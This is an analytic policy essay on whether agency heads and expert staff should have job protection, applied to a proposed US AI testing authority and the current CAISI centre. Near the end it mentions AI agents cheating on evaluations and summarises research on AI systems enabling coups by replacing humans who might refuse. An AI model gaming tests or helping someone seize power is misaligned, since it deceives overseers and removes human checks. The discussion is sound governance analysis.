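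He also cites a 2023 study by Neal Devins and David Lewis, which found little correlation between an agency's legal protections and its reputation for independence. Attorneys general have always been removable at will, yet until the current administration they tried to keep prosecutions free of politics. The legal scholar Adrian Vermeule argued in *Conventions of Agency Independence* (2016) that legal protection is neither necessary nor sufficient for independence, which depends more on unwritten rules about what politicians may do. Tillis's defence of the Federal Reserve looks like an example of such a rule in practice.

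Price thinks losing staff protection would be "a bigger deal" because the threat of dismissal affects staff more than commissioners. A dismissed commissioner can expect to find another good job, and dismissal by the other party's president might even improve her reputation. An administrative law judge or an FBI agent may depend much more on their salary.

Protected staff can also make it politically damaging for a superior to ignore the law or the evidence. If the staff will not change a finding, the superior has to overrule it and take responsibility. Price quotes a 2025 Supreme Court opinion in which Justice Kavanaugh found that such an arrangement preserves "both expertise and accountability".

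Commissioners' shorter tenures strengthen the case for protecting staff. Feinstein and Zaring (2024) studied 684 commissioners at 11 major commissions and found that members other than the chair served an average of 6.0 years in the 1980s but 3.9 in the 2010s. Changes in the law had also moved power from these members to chairs and agency staff. If staff now do more to shape decisions, their independence matters more than it used to.

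*Testing the Independence Hypothesis*, a study described in ProMarket, found that legal limits on removing commissioners had no practical effect while both parties accepted that agencies should be independent, but began to matter as the parties moved apart. This suggests that polarisation made the protection useful, whereas Price sees polarisation as a reason why protecting commissioners achieves little.

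Both can be right, because protection matters most to members from the party out of power. It keeps them on the board, though it does not make a president's own appointees neutral. The Partnership for Public Service's *Dismantling Independence* counted 16 Democrats whom Trump had dismissed from 11 boards that must include both parties but whose members had no such protection. Nearly 40 percent of such boards had no Democrats left. A lone commissioner can rarely win a vote, but she can read the staff's work and publish a dissent.

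Price's point about politicised commissions also applies poorly to the NRC. He himself lists it among the bodies whose technical work still deserves independence, and he hopes politicians will protect that work now that the courts will not. His point about salaries does not fit nuclear engineers well either, because engineers under pressure can leave for industry, and the agency then loses their honest findings too.

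### What a head can do to protected staff

The main objection to relying on staff protection is that an agency head can get around it without dismissing anyone. She can overrule a finding, ignore it, move its author to other work, or stop having staff study the question. The right to contest a dismissal is little help in these cases.

Like Baker and colleagues, Price argues that staff protection is constitutional because superiors can usually reverse what their staff decide. The more firmly a court accepts this argument, the less the protection can do to stop a determined agency head.

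How much this matters depends on what the agency produces. BLS's product is its staff's findings. A commissioner who disliked the unemployment rate could not replace it with a different number without many people noticing. She would have to work indirectly, perhaps by changing a method or dropping a series, and under Matsumoto's promise even that would need the career staff's approval.

At the NRC and the Federal Reserve, the staff's findings mostly inform decisions that other people make. The commissioners can adopt a new radiation rule even if every health physicist in the agency objects, and the governors can vote for lower interest rates when their economists forecast rising inflation. Both may be acting lawfully, because Congress gave them the decision. Protecting the staff of such a body helps keep their advice honest, but its leaders can still reject that advice.

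Price's ranking fits a statistical agency better than a licensing body or a central bank. If Trump could have replaced the Federal Reserve's governors at will, job protections for their economists would not have stopped him from controlling interest rates.

### Deciding, finding and objecting

Only agency heads can sign licences, vote on rules and interest rates, answer for the agency before Congress, and refuse a White House request on the agency's behalf. An engineer can only refuse to do her own part, and her manager can give that work to someone else.

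The staff control what information reaches the head of an agency. Suppose an NRC engineer calculates that a new reactor's emergency cooling has a smaller safety margin than the applicant claims. If her manager can dismiss her at will and wants the permit out on time, she may describe the margin as acceptable with some uncertainty. Five fully independent commissioners would then approve the permit in good faith. Their own job protection would not help, because they would not know there was a problem to consider.

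If her job is secure, she is more likely to report the smaller margin. If she does, the commissioners can still approve the reactor, but they will know what she found, and her calculation will be in the agency's files. If the cooling later fails, investigators could find out who knew about the problem and who accepted the risk.

Staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission have two formal ways to object. Under the Non-Concurrence Process, employees who disagree with a document they worked on can explain why in writing, and managers must respond. The Differing Professional Opinions Program lets staff challenge a position the agency has already adopted. Both rest on the agency's own directives, which its leaders can change, and neither is much use to employees who fear losing their jobs for using it.

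Written objections are most useful when people outside the agency can read them. In their September letter, Kaptur and Murray asked the NRC for every non-concurrence and differing opinion on the changes made under Trump's order, along with managers' responses and the commissioners' vote sheets. Those files should show whether the agency's engineers think the faster reviews are safe. Both lawmakers were in the minority when they wrote, but Democrats won control of Congress in November. From January 2027, Democrats will chair the committees that oversee the NRC and can subpoena the files if the agency has not produced them.

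## Staffing a government AI authority

The United States already has a small federal body that tests advanced AI systems. It opened in early 2024 as the U.S. AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. By October 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, a name that uses Trump's preferred term for AI.

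NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes a centre that signs voluntary agreements with AI developers and leads unclassified tests of whether their systems could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. The description mentions no power to stop a company from releasing a model. The centre must also guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, so the same staff examine the industry's products and promote its interests abroad.

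The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). If each evaluator cost $250,000 in pay, benefits and overheads, the $10 million would cover 40 people and leave nothing for computing.

### Changes at the top of the centre

The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025. In April 2026 the administration chose Collin Burns to lead the centre but removed him within days. MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI* cites a Washington Post report that the White House acted after realising Burns had worked for the AI company Anthropic. His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's science office in Trump's first term. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in July that Fall had resigned after three months. The Commerce Department gave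 CyberScoop no reason for his exit and made NIST's director, Arvind Raman, the acting head.

The White House meanwhile became more involved in the centre. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that Lutnick had invited two White House officials to co-manage the centre in the spring, and that three of its senior staff would move to the White House and report to them. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November, two former officials said the White House had asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its offices. Critics feared someone might soften the centre's findings to please the industry. Others thought being nearer the president could bring the centre more attention and money, which it needs.

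The administration could do all this without taking away anyone's legal rights. The centre's head had no job protection, and an evaluator's right to appeal a dismissal does not let her choose who reads her drafts.

In August, members of Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on the safety of certain AI systems. It still publishes some work. NIST's list includes an item on GLM-5.3, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released that month, and draft guidance open for comment until February 2027. But most of the recent assessments on the list are of Chinese models, and an unfavourable result for a Chinese model causes the administration no difficulty.

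### Recent hires and the February 2025 dismissals

The centre recruits through the ordinary federal jobs site. In one vacancy notice, NIST classes its AI research scientists as IT specialists, accepts only U.S. citizens and says reviewers will read no more than two pages of a résumé. *NIST's CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities* (Smith, 2026) reports that in March 2026 the centre also invited AI experts to register their interest, though NIST warns that registering is not applying. Since late 2023, OPM has let agencies hire some AI specialists directly, without the usual ranking of candidates. This fills posts faster, but new employees still have to serve long enough to earn appeal rights.

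Many employees of a young agency are still on probation. In February 2025 OPM had agencies dismiss thousands of probationary employees, many with form letters that cited poor performance. The press reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss up to 500 people, and the year-old AI Safety Institute was among the most exposed offices because so many of its staff were new. NIST dismissed about 70 people in early March. There appears to be no public count of how many came from the institute.

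Unions and other groups sued in *American Federation of Government Employees v. Office of Personnel Management*. In March 2025 Judge William Alsup, in San Francisco, ordered six departments to reinstate dismissed employees, but the Supreme Court suspended the order within weeks. In September 2025 Alsup ruled that OPM had acted unlawfully, because Congress gave the power to dismiss these employees to their agencies. He still refused to order reinstatement, because many of the employees had found other work, their agencies had reorganised, and he expected the Supreme Court to overturn such an order. He told agencies to correct the personnel files and to tell employees in writing that they had not been dismissed for their performance.

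A corrected personnel file helps an AI evaluator get another job, but it doesn't help finish the test she was running when she left.

Probation has since become harder to pass. Under an order Trump signed in April 2025, a probationary employee's job ends automatically unless the agency certifies in writing that keeping her would advance the public interest. A manager who dislikes a new evaluator's findings can therefore let her job end by leaving the certification unsigned. Government hiring policy may also put more people in this position. *OPM tells agencies to put tech recruiting at the center* (Newhouse, 2026) reports a government-wide goal that at least a third of outside hires be early-career workers.

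### AI and technology posts on the June 2026 list

Trump's June 2026 order reclassified the jobs of some of the government's senior technologists, including chief information officers, a chief technology officer, a chief information security officer and senior staff who oversee AI, according to the Miami Herald's *Trump's 'At-Will' Employment Order*. These people mostly manage how agencies buy and use technology. *Trump Moves 8,000 Feds into Schedule Policy/Career Roles* (McKenzie, 2026) gives examples from three science agencies, including the deputy directors for research at the National Institutes of Health, but mentions nobody at NIST. No public report appears to list an evaluator from the centre among those reclassified.

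A later list could include them. The schedule's criteria cover people who help draft guidance, and the centre's mandate includes writing guidelines for the security of AI systems. An evaluator who spends most of the year running tests and a few weeks on such guidelines might qualify. If the president moved her job to the schedule during her probationary year, she would still gain competitive status at the end of that year, according to the text in the Federal Register. That status would help her transfer to another agency, but the centre could still dismiss her at will.

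### The regulators proposed in Congress

Three bills would replace voluntary testing with a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. None had become law by early December 2026. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them:

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
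| Who tests the models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| What a developer must satisfy | No binding federal safety standards | Approval before release | Safety standards set by the government |
| When it would take effect | Not stated in the comparison | Not stated in the comparison | Emergency orders almost at once, most other measures after 18 months |

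Hashim and colleagues do not mention any protection from dismissal for the regulator's head or staff. The sponsors' announcement of the SAFE AI outline, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), does not mention any either. It promises civil penalties, emergency powers and "an outside set of eyes" on the companies' work. The sponsors were still asking experts for advice on the text.

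The FRONTIER Act grew out of a draft called the Great American AI Act, which gives some idea of what Congress has in mind for the head. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office announced the FRONTIER Act in July in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The earlier draft would have written the centre into law under a director appointed by the Commerce Secretary, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). It would also have authorised $100 million a year, ten times the centre's present budget, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*.

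If a final law does not mention dismissal, whoever appoints the director can normally remove her. An AI regulator created under such a law in 2027 would start with a director who has no protection from dismissal, and a president could end its staff's protection by declaring their jobs policy-influencing.

Funding matters as much as the legal terms. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), from the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, argues that a testing requirement binds only "in proportion to CAISI's capacity". A regulator with too few evaluators would have to either approve models it had barely examined or delay every release.

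### One dangerous finding under four designs

Suppose Congress creates an AI authority inside the Commerce Department. The Secretary appoints its director, who hires and dismisses the staff. No company may release a powerful new model until the director signs a safety certificate. If she refuses, the Secretary can overrule her, but only by written order.

The director remains an inferior officer because a superior can overrule her. If she had the final say over releases, she would probably be a principal officer, and after *Slaughter* Congress could not protect her from removal.

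The authority's evaluators now test an unreleased model. They find that people with basic laboratory training, who fail without help, can complete most of the steps towards making a dangerous virus when the model advises them. The company disputes the test. The administration wants the model released that week because a Chinese rival is about to launch its own.

| Step | Neither protected | Only the director protected | Only the staff protected | Both protected |
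|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lead evaluator writes up the result | The director can dismiss her without a reason | The director can dismiss her without a reason | Dismissal needs a cause that holds up on appeal | Dismissal needs a cause that holds up on appeal |
| The White House asks the director to sign | She signs or loses her job | She can refuse and stay | She signs or loses her job | She can refuse and stay |
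| The company releases the model | With a signed certificate | After a written order from the Secretary | With a signed certificate that contradicts the staff's report | After a written order from the Secretary |
| What the files contain a year later | Perhaps only a softened report and the certificate | The refusal and the order, if the director learned of the danger | The full report and the certificate | The full report, the refusal and the order |

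If neither the evaluator nor the director has job protection, the administration may not need to dismiss anyone. The evaluator knows what the administration wants, so she writes that the model gives "limited" help and recommends further study. The director signs the report in good faith, and someone reading the files later would probably think the authority found nothing serious.

Protecting only the director works if she is honest and her staff trust her. She does not need to please the White House, so she has little reason to punish an evaluator for reporting bad news. But if she wants the model released, perhaps because she came from the company that made it, her job protection makes things worse, because she can dismiss the evaluator and the president cannot easily remove her.

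When only the staff have job protection, the president can keep replacing directors until one signs the certificate. A new director could also give the evaluator other work or cut off her access to the model. The report would still exist, and the director would have signed the certificate knowing what the report said. Fear of having to explain that later to a committee or a court might stop some directors from signing, but not all.

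Even if both are protected, the model can still be released. The Secretary can sign the order, and the president can dismiss a Secretary who refuses. The government would use the same powers to overrule the evaluators if their test were wrong. Protection means that the decision is an informed one and that a named person made it.

How useful the record is depends on how much time investigators have. A reactor takes years to build, which gives them time to find a suppressed calculation. But a company can release an AI model in an afternoon, and if it publishes the weights (the numbers that make the model work), nobody can withdraw them.

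### Pay, contracts and findings that are hard to check

Many officials in the most senior ordinary grade earn close to $200,000, according to the Miami Herald. Leading AI companies pay experienced researchers several times that, often largely in shares. An evaluator with a standing offer from one of these companies may need legal protection less than an immigration judge does, because she has another job to go to if she is dismissed for telling the truth. But she can also leave at the first sign of interference and take her knowledge of the authority's tests with her.

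Legal protection also does not cover many of the people doing this work. Agencies often hire specialists for a fixed term or borrow them from universities. Legally, an employee whose term runs out has not been dismissed, so she has nothing to appeal. An authority could therefore protect its permanent administrators well while its best scientists depend on a renewal every year or two.

Outsiders would find it harder to notice a softened AI finding than a false unemployment rate. Economists can compare official job figures with payroll data from private firms. Outsiders who wanted to repeat a test of an unreleased model would need the model, the test questions and sometimes a laboratory, and the authority may have good reasons to keep the questions secret. Honest experts also disagree about results, so a director who wanted to bury a finding could nearly always point to a real technical doubt.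 For example, the centre's research blog has discussed how AI agents cheat on evaluations, so a high score may overstate a model's ability.

Once a model is public, independent researchers can run their own tests, and a false assurance about it may be disproved within a month. Job protection for evaluators therefore matters most before release and for models that companies use only internally.

### When AI systems do the officials' work

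An AI authority will be tempted to automate its own testing, because people cannot keep up with the number of models. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought, describes a danger in replacing people this way. People who want to seize or abuse power have always needed soldiers, officials and technicians to cooperate, and any of them might refuse, delay or warn others. If AI systems do the same work, whoever controls the systems no longer needs those people's consent. The paper is mainly about armies and governments as a whole, but its argument also applies to a small testing office. A human evaluator who is asked to change a number can refuse and report the request to an inspector general, while an AI agent will make the change if its developers trained it to follow whoever gives the instructions.

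A simple calculation suggests how quickly the safeguard weakens. Suppose *n* people know of a dangerous finding, and each has the same chance, *p*, of reporting it outside the office if their superiors bury it. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody speaks up is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

| Chance that each person speaks up | Nobody speaks up, with 50 people | Nobody speaks up, with 5 people |
|---|---|---|
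| 2% | 36% | 90% |
| 10% | 0.5% | 59% |
| 30% | Almost 0% | 17% |

The fewer human evaluators an authority has, the more the protection of each one matters. An office of 50 can rely on its few boldest members to report a finding. If only five people are left to supervise the machines, the finding will probably go unreported unless each of them feels quite safe. Colleagues influence one another, so the real figures would differ, but the direction of the effect seems right.

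Automation would not necessarily make things worse. An AI system has no salary or career to lose, and its designers could make it send every result to several recipients and refuse to alter the log. Davidson and his co-authors want governments to require AI systems to obey the law and refuse to help with a coup. But someone has to check that a system behaves this way, and a president could dismiss people without job protection who reported that it did not.

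### The case against insulation

Hashim and colleagues report that the SAFE AI Act would let CAISI limit how fast a company's models may grow in capability, which in effect would let it ban fully automated AI research. Such a decision could affect national defence and much of the economy, so voters ought to be able to remove whoever makes it. They cannot remove officials with secure jobs, which is a good reason to leave the final decision with the Secretary. This is a weaker reason to make evaluators dismissible at will, because their test results do not bind anyone.

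Experts who are supposed to advise can end up deciding. A Secretary who does not understand the tests may sign whatever the experts recommend, and the experts choose which tests to run and what score counts as dangerous. Publishing those thresholds in advance, with the Secretary's approval, would return part of that choice to an official whom voters can hold accountable through the president.

Regulatory capture is another worry, because the people who know how to test the most capable models have mostly worked for the companies that build them, and many will go back. Burns had joined Anthropic in December 2024, so it was reasonable to ask whether he could judge his former employer or its competitors fairly. But a White House that disliked Anthropic could also have removed him, and without a stated reason nobody can tell whether the motive was dislike or concern about a conflict of interest.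 Federal law already makes it a crime for officials to work on matters that affect their own financial interests, unless they have a waiver. Selling shares and stepping aside from work on a former employer's models would deal with much of the conflict, but stepping aside would also keep some experts away from the models they know best.

Job protection can make capture worse by keeping a compromised evaluator in place, but a case from bank supervision suggests it can also help an evaluator resist capture. Carmen Segarra was an examiner at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York who helped supervise Goldman Sachs. She says her superiors pressed her to change a finding that Goldman had no proper policy on conflicts of interest. The New York Fed dismissed her in 2012, seven months after she started, and says the reason was poor performance. The courts rejected her lawsuit without deciding whose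 account was right. Evaluators working inside AI companies under the SAFE AI Act could face similar pressure from managers who want to stay on good terms with the company.

The objection about poor performers is stronger here than in most agencies. One weak evaluator is 2.5 percent of a team of 40, and one whose methods are two years old may miss new dangers. An authority could limit the damage by having two people run every important test separately, and by taking a struggling evaluator off the work during the ordinary dismissal procedure. Both measures are costly for an agency with a small budget.

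### Staff terms in Britain and the European Union

Britain's AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and its staff are civil servants. The law requires the government to appoint them on merit, and they must serve governments of any party impartially. Like other British employees, they can challenge an unfair dismissal before an employment tribunal after two years of employment, a period due to fall to six months in January 2027. The institute has advertised technical jobs at up to about £145,000 a year, including an allowance on top of civil service pay.

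These terms make it easier to hire experts and harder to dismiss them for reporting an unwelcome result. The institute is still not independent, because it has no founding statute and ministers set its direction, as they did in 2025 when they changed "Safety" in its name to "Security".

The EU's AI Office is part of the European Commission, whose permanent officials have stronger protection than most American staff. The Commission can normally dismiss them only through formal procedures for misconduct or incompetence, and they can challenge a dismissal in the EU's General Court. They also may not take instructions from any government. But many of the office's technical specialists are contract agents, who can usually stay for no more than six years and whom the Commission can dismiss with notice. Brussels and Washington therefore share a weakness, which is that permanent administrators have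 more job security than the people who test the models.

### Partial remedies

Congress could address reclassification with one sentence in the law stating that people who test AI systems do not hold policy-influencing positions. A president could then not remove their Chapter 75 rights by reclassifying them, while the director and policy advisers would remain subject to the rules that apply elsewhere in government. The sentence would not help recent hires, who do not yet have those rights, so Congress would also have to give them a hearing outside the agency when they claim they were fired over a finding.

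A fixed term gives little protection without a rule limiting dismissal, as the firing of the labour statistics commissioner showed. For scientists on temporary contracts, the length of the term matters more. The authority could hire evaluators for a single, non-renewable five-year term and allow dismissal only for cause. They would then have no reason to please whoever would otherwise decide on an extension, though the authority would lose some good people when their terms ended.

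A duty to publish would protect evaluators' findings rather than the evaluators themselves. Congress could require the authority to publish a summary of each test, signed by the evaluators who ran it, before a model is released. The law would have to specify exactly what they may publish, because full reports could reveal trade secrets or help someone build a weapon, and federal employees who disclose a company's secrets without legal authority commit a crime. It would also have to override any broader duty of confidentiality. McKenzie notes that in spring 2026 the administration planned to make all federal workers sign agreements not to share "confidential" information.

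The authority could send the dangerous details to Congress in private. If the leaders of both parties on the oversight committees received each report at the same time as the Secretary, a later director could not quietly withdraw it. Administrations of both parties have objected that such simultaneous reports interfere with the president's supervision of the executive branch. But Congress may soon be willing to receive them. According to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026), Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, set out a framework in October that includes a federal testing role. Her party takes control of Congress in January 2027.

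Outside review puts a copy of the evidence beyond the administration's control. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has given leading developers until December 31, 2026 to hire external safety auditors. The FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts would also rely on outside verifiers. An auditor whom the company chooses and pays has a reason to stay on good terms with it. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that government testing could be faster and more independent, since there are only about five leading developers. Joint tests with a foreign institute may be a better check, because American officials cannot edit the foreign institute's report. The centre has already run joint exercises with Britain's institute. The EU has a panel of independent scientists who can formally alert the AI Office to a dangerous model, a power that does not depend on the office's managers.

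The Federal Reserve is the most ambitious model, but Congress could copy only parts of it. Members of a new AI board could not be sure of the protection from dismissal that Fed governors have. Funding outside the annual budget is easier to defend, since the Supreme Court upheld a similar arrangement for the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2024. Fees from AI developers could pay for the authority, but it would then depend on money from the companies it tests.

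Control over its own staff is the riskiest feature of the Federal Reserve to copy, because it protects the economists only while the governors are hard to remove. If an AI director has the same power but the Secretary can dismiss her at will, the president can control every evaluator through her. The law also lets the Federal Reserve's regional banks dismiss employees "at pleasure", so the governors' job protection did not help Segarra at the New York bank.
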